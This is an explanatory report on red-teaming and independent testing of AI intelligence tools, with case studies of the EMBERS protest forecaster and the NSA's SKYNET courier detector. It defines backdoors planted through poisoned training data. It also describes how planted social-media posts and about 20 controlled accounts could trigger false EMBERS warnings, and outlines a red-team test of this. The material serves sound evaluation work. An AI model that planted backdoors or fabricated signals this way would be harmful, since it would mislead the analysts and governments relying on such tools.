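# Red-teaming and independent validation of AI-enabled intelligence systems: what continuous adversarial testing can and cannot establish

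## Intelligence tools, red teams and independent tests: the basic terms

An AI-enabled intelligence system is a tool that uses machine learning to collect, sort or interpret information for intelligence officers, or to make forecasts from it. Machine learning builds software from examples. Usually, developers supply many images or texts labelled with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the program's numerical settings until its outputs match those answers. Agencies want these tools largely because they collect more information than their staff can read. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021) quotes a 2017 estimate by Robert Cardillo, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the United States. He said the agency would need eight million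 analysts to work by hand through the commercial images it expected over the next twenty years.

In red-teaming, people or programs act as an adversary or a hostile user to find a system's failures. Red-teaming is continuous when a team repeats it throughout the system's life, as the model, its data and its adversaries change. In independent validation, people who neither built the system nor depend on its success check whether it does its intended job. The US government groups both under test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red team" to Prussian war games that used red pieces for the enemy, and says the Central Intelligence Agency set up a unit called the Red Cell after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

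### Four roles

Ish and his co-authors at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, sort the tools into four roles according to how their output is used.

Automated analysis changes material before an analyst reads it. For example, a program might transcribe an intercepted telephone call, translate it and write a summary. Collection support directs the gathering of new information, as when a program uses intercepted signals to point a camera at a vehicle. Evaluation support examines the agency's own work. A program might sort reports by the government's list of intelligence priorities and identify which priorities get too little coverage. Information prioritisation orders material by flagging the reports that an analyst is likely to find useful.

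One product can fill several roles. The intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, funded a programme to forecast cyberattacks using unconventional sources such as social media. Its warnings serve as prioritisation because they direct an analyst's attention, and as automated analysis because they predict when and how an attack will come.

Sorting tools by role is useful because errors have different consequences in each. A false alarm from a prioritisation tool wastes an analyst's time, and one from a collection tool wastes sensor time that could have been used elsewhere. A mistranslated call can mislead a government. An error in evaluation support may lead officials to cut the wrong programme. Ish and colleagues therefore distinguish performance, which is how well a system does a narrowly defined task, from effectiveness, which is whether it serves the purpose behind the task. For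 a self-driving car, performance is how often the software recognises a stop sign, and effectiveness is how often the car stops at one. Nearly all published test results measure performance.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a program checks 1,000 aerial photographs and flags those in which it detects a tank. Twenty of the photographs contain one. Each photograph falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it contains a tank and whether the program flags it.

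| | Program flags it | Program passes over it |
|---|---|---|
| Tank present (20) | 18 hits | 2 misses |
| No tank (980) | 42 false alarms | 938 correct passes |

Recall is the share of real tanks that the program flags, here 18 out of 20, or 90 per cent. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 18 out of 60, or 30 per cent. An analyst who opens the flagged pictures will find a tank in fewer than one in three, and she will not see the one tank in ten that the program missed.

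Both numbers are necessary, because a program can do well on pictures with tanks and badly on pictures without them, or the reverse. If one program has better recall and another raises fewer false alarms, someone has to decide which error is worse before calling either program better. The same choice arises within a single program, because many classifiers give each picture a score and the developers choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the number of false alarms, so a high recall figure on its own may only reflect a low threshold.

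Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. It is the figure people quote most readily, but it is misleading for rare events. The program in the table is right in 956 of 1,000 cases, or 95.6 per cent. A program that never flagged anything would be right in 980, or 98 per cent. Ish and his co-authors give the example of a missile warning system. A base is not under attack most of the time, so the system can have high accuracy even if it performs poorly when an attack comes. The base rate is the share of cases that are of the kind sought, here 2 per cent. As it falls, precision falls too, even if the program has not changed.

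The value of a given score also depends on how much of the output the analyst has time to review. In the RAND model of a prioritisation tool, changing that fraction can change which of two systems finds more useful items.

### The kinds of test

Verifying a tool means checking it against its specification, while validating it means checking that it does the job its users need done. A tank recogniser whose contract requires 90 per cent recall on desert photographs could pass verification and still be useless to an office that watches a forest. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also applies the terms to data: verified data are good enough to train a credible model, and validated data suit the intended use and environment. Developers use "validation set" in a different sense, to mean a portion of their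 own examples that they use to tune the model during training. A good score on that set is not independent validation, because the developers used the set to build the system.

Armed forces also divide testing by stage. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes the traditional scheme. Developmental testing runs through design and purchase. It helps engineers and checks the product against technical specifications and the contract. In operational testing, which comes afterwards, representative users work with the system under conditions as close as possible to its intended use, and independent evaluators judge whether it can accomplish the mission. For aircraft, the two phases do not overlap, and a system that fails the second goes back to the first.

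The study's committee concluded that this division does not hold for AI. Developers have to keep retraining a model after release as conditions change, so the version in use next month may not be the one that passed. Further training can also make a model worse. Ish and colleagues cite double descent, in which some kinds of model get better, then worse, then better again as training proceeds, and they suggest testing again after every round of training as one remedy. They also advise regular re-evaluation of models that are not retrained, because the world around them changes.

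Red-teaming can take place at any of these stages. Majumdar and colleagues' working definition is structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's collaboration, though they add that the field has no agreed scope or criteria for it. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, ordinary test plans need red-teaming as a supplement because they sample a range of conditions and interpolate between them, assuming that behaviour changes smoothly. With many machine-learning models, a very small change in the input can produce a sharply different output, so failures may lie between the tested points. The guidebook therefore treats average and worst-case performance as separate things to measure. For the worst case, it recommends sequential red-teaming, in which the result of each trial guides the choice of the next.

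This guided search makes red-teaming good at finding failures, but it also means that red-teaming does not by itself measure how often they occur. Suppose a red team tries 500 altered photographs and 100 of them fool the recogniser. That 20 per cent rate reflects this team, the tricks it knew and the time it had. The program could still get only one in a thousand ordinary photographs wrong, and a better-equipped opponent might fool it more than 20 per cent of the time. To estimate how often the kind of failure the red team found occurs in practice, testers have to count the cases in a random sample of the material the tool will process in actual use.

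Red-teaming does supply a list of things worth testing. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), from the same Air Force study, describes a division of labour in which red teams find ways to attack a model, developers build defences against those attacks, and test staff check whether the defences work.

### What independence can mean

People call a test independent for several different reasons, and a test can be independent in one respect and in no other.

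The most obvious form of independence is separate staff. The people who built a system share the assumptions that went into it, and a new team may not. Separate data matters because a developer who has seen the test items can fit the model to them, even unintentionally. The Pentagon guidebook calls a test dataset independent if none of its items were used to train the model. That is a modest standard, since the developer may still have the dataset. Sequestered data, which the developers never see, gives stronger protection, but that protection weakens if a developer repeatedly submits new versions and learns each score.

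Separate funding is harder to arrange. A testing firm that hopes the programme office will hire it again has some reason to word a bad result gently. A tester's influence also depends on whether it may publish the result, which can embarrass the agency, or block the system's release. A tester with neither power can only advise. In the Air Force's traditional scheme, operational testing has real force because a system that fails is not fielded. Law and policy determine which of these protections an agency must provide.

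A British proposal shows how the evaluation of an AI system can be independent in some respects but not others. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) studied the use of AI in intelligence assessment for the Joint Intelligence Organisation and for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. It recommended a formal accreditation programme that would require AI models to meet minimum standards of robustness, security and transparency. Each organisation would do its own technical checks of a system for a particular problem, and the accreditors would approve its process for doing so. There is a good practical case for this, because the organisation has the secret data and knows the problem. But the organisation that wants to use the tool would also judge how well it performs the task, and the outside check would mainly cover the organisation's procedures.

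### Why intelligence is hard to test

Intelligence judgments can be harder to check than weather forecasts. A weather service finds out the next day whether it rained, but an analyst who judged that a foreign minister was about to resign may never find out whether the minister considered it. Even a successful warning can look wrong afterwards, because if the police prevent the attack, the record shows a forecast of an attack that didn't happen.

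Scoring requires ground truth, the record of what was really the case. In practice this usually means the labels in a test file, which is how the Pentagon guidebook's glossary defines the term for models that learn from labelled examples. If an analyst supplied those labels from the same blurred photographs, a high score shows that the program agrees with the analyst, but both may be wrong. The problem is greater when the task is to explain events rather than spot objects, and determining causes is much harder to score than identifying events. Hughes and colleagues found that, without a robust assurance process, British decision-makers generally had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to determine causes.

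Measuring effectiveness is even harder, because it requires knowing what would have happened if policymakers had acted on other information. Ish and colleagues at RAND describe how the Office of the Director of National Intelligence approached this problem for collection programmes in 2016. Among other things, it counted how often finished intelligence cited a programme's reports and asked intelligence professionals and consumers how valuable they found the reports. Ish and colleagues note that this measures consumer satisfaction.

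Requiring a program only to do as well as the people it replaces is a weaker safeguard than it seems. A program and a person with the same error rate may make mistakes on different pictures. If the person errs in poor light and the program errs in crowded scenes, the two are not equivalent when the badly lit pictures are the important ones. The scale of use also often changes. If human reviewers check a sample of intelligence products for lack of objectivity, and a program replaces them and checks every product, it will wrongly flag many more analysts even with the same false positive rate.

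Rarity also makes recall hard to measure. The recognisers' test above contained only 20 tanks, and finding 18 of them is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with a true recall anywhere from about 70 to about 97 per cent. Narrowing that range would take more photographs of tanks, not of empty fields. For some of the events that agencies care about, such as coups or attacks by a particular group, there may not be many more past cases to test on.

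The data are also secret, so outsiders test on substitutes. The RAND report gives a civilian parallel. People don't like to hand over private email, so one of the larger public collections for testing spam filters consists of Enron employees' work email, which became public through the fraud investigation. It is unclear how closely email from one company engaged in a massive fraud resembles other people's. It is also unclear how closely a public set of satellite images resembles an agency's own.

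Finally, the subjects of intelligence do not want agencies to see them. An adversary may field a tank that no one had photographed when the testers assembled their test set. The National Academies also warn that camouflage, concealment and deception can mislead a model in use and corrupt the data that developers use to train the next one, without anyone breaking into a computer.

### What a clean test establishes

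Any test on a sample leaves some uncertainty. In an example from the RAND report, a tank recogniser labels 72 of 100 images correctly, but a test on millions of images might show that its true accuracy is 67.5 per cent and that the first score was slightly high by chance. Error bars show this uncertainty, and for 72 out of 100 they run from about 62.5 to 80 per cent. They can mislead when there are many of them. If a system identifies ten types of tank, and each accuracy figure has a 95 per cent chance of lying within its error bars, the chance that at least one lies outside can be as high as 40 per cent.

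A special case comes up whenever a developer reports that a system passed every trial. No failures in n trials does not mean a failure rate of zero. Let p be the true chance of failure on each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through all n without a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p at which so clean a run would happen only one time in twenty:

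(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. A system that failed 1 per cent of the time would pass all 300 trials in just under 5 per cent of attempts, so a system with a higher failure rate would be unlikely to produce this result. By the same rule, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 10,000.

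The bound depends on two assumptions: the testers draw their trials from the same mix of cases that the system will meet in use, and nobody chooses inputs to make the system fail.

Distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use, violates the first assumption. Shift can be sudden, as with the new tank, but the National Academies stress that it often comes gradually, through changes in the landscape, dirt on a sensor or an update to the sensor's software, and that it is hard to detect. A model cannot reliably signal that an input is unlike anything in its training data. The Air Force study treats it as certain that a deployed model will meet conditions absent from that data.

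The damage to the bound is easy to work out. Suppose a share s of the cases in real use is of a kind that the test never included, say photographs taken in snow. The clean test says nothing about these, and in the worst case the system fails on all of them. The upper limit on the overall failure rate is then no longer 3/n but

s + (1 − s) × 3/n

With 300 clean trials and snow in 5 per cent of real photographs, the limit rises from 1 per cent to about 6 per cent. A million clean trials in good weather would lower it only to 5 per cent, because more good-weather trials don't reduce the 5 per cent that snow adds.

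The arithmetic also fails when an adversary breaks the second assumption. A recogniser that goes wrong on one input in 100,000 will almost certainly show no failures in 300 random trials, and the bound of 1 per cent will be true. But an opponent who discovers one of those inputs, perhaps a pattern of paint, can put it on every vehicle he owns, and the failure rate then depends on how often he uses it. A red team that finds nothing in 300 attempts cannot claim the 3/n bound either, because its attempts are not random draws.

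A result against an adversary therefore has to come with a threat model, a statement of what the assumed adversary knows, can do and wants. One threat model for the tank recogniser might assume a tank crew that can hang nets and paint panels but has never seen the program. Another might assume a supplier who can plant a backdoor by adding altered pictures to the training data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger the supplier chooses. The National Academies judge it intractable to test for every possible trigger. Trials with nets and paint, however many, do not establish any limit on what the supplier could do.

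## EMBERS: protest forecasts scored by an outside evaluator

No developer can train a model on an event before it happens, so future events make very good sequestered data. IARPA used them this way in its Open Source Indicators programme, which funded competing teams to forecast civil unrest, election results and disease outbreaks from public data. The programme ran from April 2012 to April 2015, according to IARPA's *Open Source Indicators (OSI)*. Virginia Tech, Raytheon BBN Technologies and HRL Laboratories led the three teams. Goodman, in *The EMBERS Project Can Predict the Future With Twitter*, calls Virginia Tech's system, EMBERS, the most successful of the three.

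### How EMBERS produced a warning

*'Beating the News' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that took in about 15 gigabytes of data a day, including tweets, news, blogs and exchange rates. Its civil unrest forecasts covered ten Latin American countries. From November 2012, it sent roughly 40 warnings a day without human review.

EMBERS ran five models side by side. The planned-protest model searched for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. A regression model used daily counts of protest-related words, exchange rates and the number of people using Tor, a network that hides its users' identity and location. Another model started from a few words such as "protest" and "march" and added terms that Twitter users were combining with them, which is how EMBERS picked up Venezuelan protests over a shortage of toilet paper. A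 fourth model followed topics as they spread from Twitter users to their followers. The baseline model found the kinds of protest that had recurred over the previous three months and forecast that they would happen again, without using any current signals.

The last stage removed duplicates, filled in missing details with the most common past values, and suppressed warnings with low predicted scores. Each finished warning gave a date, a city, the group that would protest, the reason, whether the protest would be violent, and a probability.

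### The record of events

EMBERS emailed every warning to IARPA and to MITRE, the American non-profit that evaluated the warnings, and the date of the email counted as the date of the forecast. MITRE's analysts read newspapers from the ten countries and entered each protest they found in a monthly list called the Gold Standard Report, under the same headings as the warnings. The Virginia Tech team had no part in compiling it, and IARPA set the scoring rules. The scoring was therefore independent in staff, data and criteria. However, the developers published the results and chose which months to show in several of their tables.

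The report served as ground truth, but it recorded only what newspapers had printed. If EMBERS correctly forecast a village protest that no newspaper covered, the warning counted as a false alarm. If an analyst entered the same protest twice, EMBERS was expected to forecast two events.

Errors of this kind are common in records of unrest. *Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events*, a 2016 article in *Science*, compared two automated databases that turn news reports into lists of events and found an average correlation between them of only 0.317 across Latin America, although they agreed better during large surges. One of EMBERS's models used both databases as inputs. The same research also examined MITRE's hand-coded report. Northeastern University, where one of the researchers worked, says all four databases in the study fell short on reliability and validity.

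EMBERS also learned from earlier months of MITRE's report. This was legitimate because the test events still lay in the future, but it meant that EMBERS was learning to forecast what MITRE would report. An agency with a different list of protests could get different scores from the same warnings. Outsiders can at least study how the programme defined its events, because Reed published its handbook in *Open Source Indicators Project* to accompany the ground-truth data.

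### Matching warnings to events

With forty warnings a day and hundreds of protests a month, scoring EMBERS required rules for matching warnings to events. A warning could match an event only if both were in the same country, the predicted and actual dates were no more than seven days apart, and EMBERS had sent the warning before a newspaper reported the event. A stricter version also required the predicted and actual locations to be within 300 kilometres of each other. A program then chose the one-to-one pairs that gave the highest total quality score.

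This procedure is lenient toward the forecaster. The more warnings a system sends, the more likely it is that one will fit any given protest. In one month that Ramakrishnan and colleagues report, EMBERS had a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.45 in Brazil. Because each match uses up one warning and one event, these figures imply about 2.2 warnings for every recorded protest. In Paraguay, where recall was 0.65 and precision was 1.0, there were only 0.65 warnings per protest. The ten-country averages for that month, 0.82 for recall and 0.69 for precision, describe neither country well.

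The developers also tried a stricter matching rule, which required matched events to occur in the same order as their warnings. This produced fewer matches and lower quality, but EMBERS still outperformed a simple comparison model.

### The five scores

Lead time is the number of days between when a warning is sent and when a newspaper first reports the event. This definition follows from IARPA's aim, stated in its *OSI Overview Briefing*, to "anticipate the news". If a protest takes place on Monday and the papers first report it on Wednesday, a warning sent on Tuesday has a lead time of one day, even though the protest is over.

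A forecast that uses no current information can also easily have a long lead time. The baseline model issued its warnings two weeks ahead because it predicted that last month's protests would recur, and it could make that prediction at any time.

Quality measures how well the details of a warning fit the event. It is the sum of four scores, each between 0 and 1:

quality = date + location + event type + population

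The date score is 1 for the right day and loses one seventh for each day of error. In the version the team used in 2016, the location score is 1 for the right city and falls to 0 at a distance of 300 kilometres. The event-type score gives a third of a point for forecasting civil unrest at all, a third for the right reason and a third for correctly forecasting whether there would be violence. The population score is 1 for the right group and 0 for any other.

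*EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) scores a real warning against an event in MITRE's report. On 3 March 2013, EMBERS forecast that people in education would hold a non-violent protest about employment and wages in the Brazilian city of Curitiba on 10 March. The event in the report was a non-violent protest about housing, also by people in education, on 8 March in Matinhos, 84.5 kilometres away. A newspaper reported it on 9 March.

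| | Forecast | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Education | Education | 1.00 |
| Event type | Wages, non-violent | Housing, non-violent | 0.66 |
| Date | 10 March | 8 March | 1 − 2/7 = 0.71 |
| Location | Curitiba | Matinhos | 1 − 84.5/300 = 0.72 |
| Quality | | | 3.09 |

The warning had a lead time of six days and scored 3.09 out of 4, about the average for EMBERS in its second year. But an analyst who had told a minister to expect a pay protest in Curitiba on the 10th would probably not claim to have predicted a housing protest in another town on the 8th. The warning may also have been a forecast of a different event, or of one that never happened, and been paired with the housing protest because no better match was available.

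The score also depends on the formula. The 2014 paper had two other ways of scoring location. One gave a third of a point each for the right country, state and city, which would put the same warning at about 3.04. The other used distance but never went below 0.33, which would put the warning at about 3.18. These differences are small for one warning, but they are about as large as some of the gaps between EMBERS's results and its targets.

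The probability score rewards warnings whose stated confidence fits the outcome. Let p be the probability attached to a warning, and let o be 1 if the warning matched an event and 0 if it did not. Then

probability score = 1 − (o − p)²

For example, EMBERS gave a probability of 0.87 to a warning about a protest in Quito in January 2014. MITRE's report listed a protest there two days before the predicted date, so the warning scored 1 − 0.13², or 0.98. Without a match it would have scored 1 − 0.87², or 0.24. The programme averaged this score over all warnings, matched or not.

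Precision and recall have their usual meanings, with a match counting as a hit.

### Targets and results

Muthiah, Butler and colleagues list IARPA's targets for the end of each programme year beside EMBERS's scores, with the target first in each cell.

| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time in days | 1 / 3.89 | 3 / 7.54 | 7 / 9.76 |
| Probability score | 0.60 / 0.72 | 0.70 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.88 |
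| Quality | 3.0 / 2.57 | 3.25 / 3.1 | 3.5 / 3.4 |
| Recall | 0.50 / 0.80 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Precision | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.80 / 0.87 |

EMBERS beat the lead-time, probability and precision targets every year. It missed the quality target every year, though by less each time, and missed the last recall target by 0.01. The improvement between months 12 and 36 looks real, because precision rose from 0.59 to 0.87 while recall hardly moved. The change between months 12 and 24 is harder to interpret, because precision rose steeply while recall fell, as happens when a team sets its system to suppress more warnings.

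The probability targets were less demanding than they look. A system that gave every warning a probability of 0.5 would lose exactly 0.25 each time, whatever happened, and its score of 0.75 would meet the targets for the first two years without any skill at telling good warnings from bad ones. A better comparison is a system that gave every warning the same probability, equal to the share that turned out to match. At month 36 that share was 0.87, so this system would have scored 1 − 0.87 × 0.13, or 0.89, against EMBERS's 0.88. It would also have scored slightly higher than EMBERS in the two earlier years. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody knows the year's precision in advance, but it suggests that most of the rise in the probability score came from the rise in precision. EMBERS's probabilities did carry some information, because the 2014 paper reports that warnings with higher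 probabilities matched more often.

The developers built a base-rate model that shows what quality scores an uninformed forecaster would get. It issued warnings at the rate events had occurred in the past three months. From September to December 2013, it averaged about 2.5 when both systems were scored on place names and 2.9 when they were scored on distance. EMBERS averaged about 3.2 and 3.4. EMBERS therefore added about 0.5 to 0.7 points on a four-point scale, and the rest of its score came from the regularity of Latin American protest and lenient matching of warnings to events. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had put the two margins at 0.4 and 1.0 in a March 2014 preprint, so their size seems to depend a good deal on how the comparison is made. The developers also did this analysis themselves, whereas MITRE had produced the monthly scores.

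None of the five scores measures effectiveness. According to Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, some analysts set EMBERS to send many warnings, then sifted them using their usual methods. Others wanted only the most reliable warnings, to study a single country or test a theory about the causes of unrest. The published results do not show whether either group reached better judgments with the tool than without it.

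### Brazil in 2013 and Venezuela in 2014

In June 2013 the price of public transport in Brazil rose from 3 to 3.20 reais. The protests that followed brought millions of people onto the streets and became the largest in the country's recent history. In a 2014 preprint, the developers of EMBERS claimed that it had forecast both the rise and the fall in the number of incidents. But by 2016 they reported that it had missed the initial rise, and they listed the start of the protests among its failures.

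EMBERS did much better once the movement was under way. It forecast that protests would increase roughly tenfold, spread across the country and involve the general population. It sent a warning for Fortaleza the day before about 5,000 protesters clashed with police outside a football stadium there. About 68 per cent of its warnings in this period came from the planned-protest model, because by then people were announcing marches on social media and in the press.

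EMBERS forecast Venezuela's protests of February and March 2014 better than it had forecast Brazil's. After an attempted rape on a campus in San Cristóbal, students joined protests that had begun in January over insecurity, inflation and shortages. EMBERS detected some of the first calls to protest around the city. It correctly forecast that people in education would take part and that the protests would turn violent, and it closely followed the later spike in numbers. *Capturing Planned Protests from Open Source Indicators* (Muthiah, Huang and colleagues, 2016) attributes the difference to the spontaneity of the Brazilian protests. In March 2014, the planned-protest model alone had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.69 in Venezuela.

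Most protests leave this kind of trail. The same team looked into 288 protests and found that 225 were announced beforehand, 49 were spontaneous, and 14 were unclear. A system that reads announcements well can therefore get a high average score while missing most of the protests that surprise a government.

The average also doesn't show when in a surge the failures occur. Suppose a country has 10 protests in the first week of an uprising and 190 in the next three, and a system misses the first 10 but forecasts the rest. Its recall for the month is 95 per cent, but the analyst needed the warning in the first week, before she could read about the uprising in a newspaper.

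The developers tried to test EMBERS separately on surprises. They used the previous three months to estimate how many protests of each kind to expect in each country, then selected cases where the actual number was more than five standard deviations from the estimate. This produced 13 surges, each in one country over one month, and EMBERS had higher recall on them than the base-rate model. But the base-rate model also forecasts from the previous three months, so it was almost bound to fail on events chosen because they departed from that pattern. Because the test treated each month as a whole, it also counted June 2013 in Brazil as a success.

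Two later failures had simpler causes. One came on 1 December 2014, when Mexicans protested in many cities on the anniversary of their president's inauguration. They used the hashtag #1DMX, which EMBERS did not recognise as a date. It forecast a nationwide event for that day but not the protests in individual cities, so it missed the peak.

In early 2015 the team replaced the component that works out dates from phrases such as "next Saturday". The new one did not handle Portuguese, so the developers translated its Spanish rules. The translated rules missed dates, including the one in a Portuguese sentence saying that demonstrators would return in fourteen days, and the planned-protest model lost much of its recall in Brazil. In March, when about a million Brazilians demonstrated against President Dilma Rousseff, EMBERS detected the start of the protests but not their sudden growth. The team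 later corrected the rules with help from language experts and tests on old data.

The failure came close to month 36 of the programme, when recall averaged 0.79 across the ten countries. Testing the new component on a few hundred Portuguese sentences with known dates before it went live would probably have exposed the fault. MITRE's monthly scoring could reveal it only after the protests had taken place.

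### Planted posts

An adversary could try to make EMBERS forecast protests that nobody was planning, or bury a real call to protest under false ones. No published test appears to have examined how EMBERS handles planted social-media content. MITRE's scores reflect any loss of accuracy caused by ordinary rumours and fake accounts, but they don't measure how EMBERS would perform against an opponent who knows how it works and writes posts to deceive it.

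A red team might begin with the published design. The planned-protest model accepted a tweet only after other users had retweeted it at least 20 times. This filters out idle remarks, but someone who controls 20 accounts can meet that threshold. For Facebook, the model searched for event pages containing "protest" or a synonym, and the pages usually included the date and place.

Researchers knew that fake accounts were a problem for this kind of forecasting. *Real-time Detection of Content Polluters in Partially Observable Twitter Networks* (2018) describes an attempt to find them among tweets about unrest in Australia, using only the limited data that Twitter supplied in real time. The study covers accounts already active on Twitter and does not establish how many false warnings a determined opponent could cause.

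One of the developers' experiments indicates how much EMBERS depended on such material. When they removed social media from its sources, precision rose by 79 per cent and recall fell by 33 per cent, relative to the full system. Lead time and quality also improved. An agency that feared manipulation could therefore run EMBERS on news and blogs alone if it accepted losing a third of the system's recall. Newspapers that repeated a false call to protest could still mislead the system.

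A direct test would have been feasible, because EMBERS stored all its incoming data and could trace each warning back to the messages behind it. A red team could have added invented announcements to a copy of an old month's data, run the system again and counted the extra warnings. Varying the number of accounts and posts would have shown how much effort it takes to trigger a false warning.

### Warnings that change the outcome

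If a government reads a forecast of a protest over fuel prices and cuts the price, the organisers may call the protest off, and MITRE would score the warning as a false alarm. Ramakrishnan and colleagues do not adjust the scores for such responses, which they present as one of the benefits of forecasting because governments can then address grievances with less harm to everyone.

In the IARPA programme the effect was probably small. Warnings went to IARPA, MITRE and some analysts who specialised in Latin America, none of whom controlled policies such as bus fares in São Paulo. IARPA described the programme as "an R&D program, not an operational global watchboard". This distance from anyone who could act on the forecasts made the test cleaner, but less like the conditions in which a government would use such a tool.

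Military warning tools face the problem in a stronger form. Raven Sentry, which US forces used in Afghanistan until 2021, warned of insurgent attacks, and its users had every reason to act on its warnings. In an invented example, insurgents plan 100 attacks and a tool sends 100 warnings, 80 of which concern real plans, so its true precision and recall are both 80 per cent. Commanders reinforce every threatened post, and the insurgents call off half of the 80 attacks the tool had forecast. The record then contains 60 attacks, 40 of them forecast, so deterrence has lowered measured precision to 40 per cent and measured recall to 67 per cent.

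A mistaken warning can also be counted as correct. Suppose it sends a patrol into a valley, where the patrol meets fighters who had no plan to attack. If the army records the clash as an attack, the warning will appear accurate. Measuring the accuracy of such a tool therefore requires a record of what commanders did after each warning, as well as a record of attacks.

Evaluators have a few ways to separate a forecast's accuracy from the effects of the response. They can score only the warnings that nobody acted on, but commanders may have ignored those because they looked weak. They can withhold a random sample of warnings, which would give an unbiased estimate but leave some soldiers unwarned. Or they can look for other evidence that an attack was planned, such as intercepted messages or prisoners' accounts, but this is slow and will miss plans that left no trace.

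## SKYNET: a courier detector tested on a handful of known couriers

EMBERS's protest forecasts could be checked against later newspaper reports. A program that scores people for secret work is harder to check, because nobody may ever learn whether the people it flags do that work. SKYNET, a programme of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, searched mobile-phone records from Pakistan for people who behaved like couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the NSA's twenty-slide presentation of the work, dated 5 June 2012. The slides describe an early experiment whose results the analysts called preliminary.

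### From phone records to a score

The NSA used metadata, which shows when, where and with whom a phone communicates but not what anyone says. Its analysts started with a few phones attributed to couriers and looked for others used in similar ways, rather than tracing calls from one suspect to the next. They compared about 55 million "selectors", identifiers such as phone numbers, that had appeared in Pakistan and had not gone outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. One person can have several selectors, so the number of people was probably smaller.

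The analysts reduced each phone's history to 80 numbers, called features. One measure of travel was the number of different cell towers a phone had used, which was higher for the couriers than for typical Pakistani users. A separate NSA presentation, also in The Intercept's *SKYNET*, lists other behaviours of interest to the programme, including repeated visits to particular places, receiving calls but never making them, often swapping SIM cards or handsets, and frequently switching the phone off.

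The first detector averaged the features of the known couriers and ranked other phones by how close they were to that average. With the threshold set to miss half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of other phones, which would be 11 million out of 55 million. Random guessing would have wrongly flagged 50 per cent.

The analysts then tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, for example whether a phone used more than 40 towers in a month and, if so, whether it made fewer than five calls. During training, the software picks the questions that best separate the couriers from everyone else. A single tree easily picks up chance patterns in its examples, so the software builds hundreds of them. It gives each tree a different random draw of the phones and, at each question, a random selection of features to choose from.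 A phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's.

With so few known couriers, the forest can easily fit coincidences. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with courier work and splits the population in half. The chance that six couriers all fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)^6, or 1 in 32. Among 80 such features, two or three would put all six on the same side by chance. The usual safeguard is to test the forest on a courier left out of its training data.

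### The seven phones

The NSA team did this with seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM identities it had received, all attributed to couriers. It held out each pair in turn, trained the forest to distinguish the other six from random Pakistani phones, and checked how highly the forest scored the one held out. With the threshold set to miss half the couriers, the forest wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the random phones.

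To get more examples, the analysts searched NSA reports for the word "courier", extracted the mobile numbers and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these numbers to the training data reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.008 per cent. But the new labels were weak, because a number could qualify by appearing in a report about couriers and having travel patterns that caught an analyst's attention. The forest was then trained on features that included travel, which had already been used to choose the numbers. The reports may also have contained other phones belonging to the seven test couriers or their companions, which would have made the test easier.

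In 2016 the technology site Ars Technica asked Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, to examine the slides. He objected that there were very few known terrorists with which to train and test the model, according to Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016). Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes his harsher criticism that the assessment is worthless if the NSA trained and tested the model on the same records.

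The NSA avoided that mistake with the couriers by holding each one out of training in turn. The slides list 100,000 random phones in training and 100,000 in testing, without indicating whether they were different phones. If they were the same, the forest had already trained on them as non-couriers, and the measured false-alarm rate would be too low. The couriers' seven pairs of numbers and SIMs may also belong to fewer than seven people. If one man had two SIMs, the forest could train on one and then identify him by the other.

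Ball's complaint about the small number of cases holds either way. The analysts set the miss rate at 50 per cent and measured the resulting false-alarm rate. Half of seven couriers is three and a half, so the forest must have missed three or four. By the exact binomial method, the true miss rate could be from about 10 to 82 per cent at 95 per cent confidence if it missed three, or about 18 to 90 per cent if it missed four. A detector that misses 82 per cent of all couriers would still catch at least four of a random seven about one time in forty. Narrowing the range to ten points either way would take about a hundred couriers.

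Even these ranges assume that the seven were a random sample of couriers. They were couriers the United States believed it had already identified. A courier who had escaped notice may have used a phone quite differently or not carried one.

The false-alarm rate is also less certain than it looks, because 0.008 per cent of 100,000 is only eight phones. A true average of about 3.5 to 16 per 100,000 phones could produce a count of eight by chance alone, which would mean between 1,900 and 8,700 false alarms across 55 million phones.

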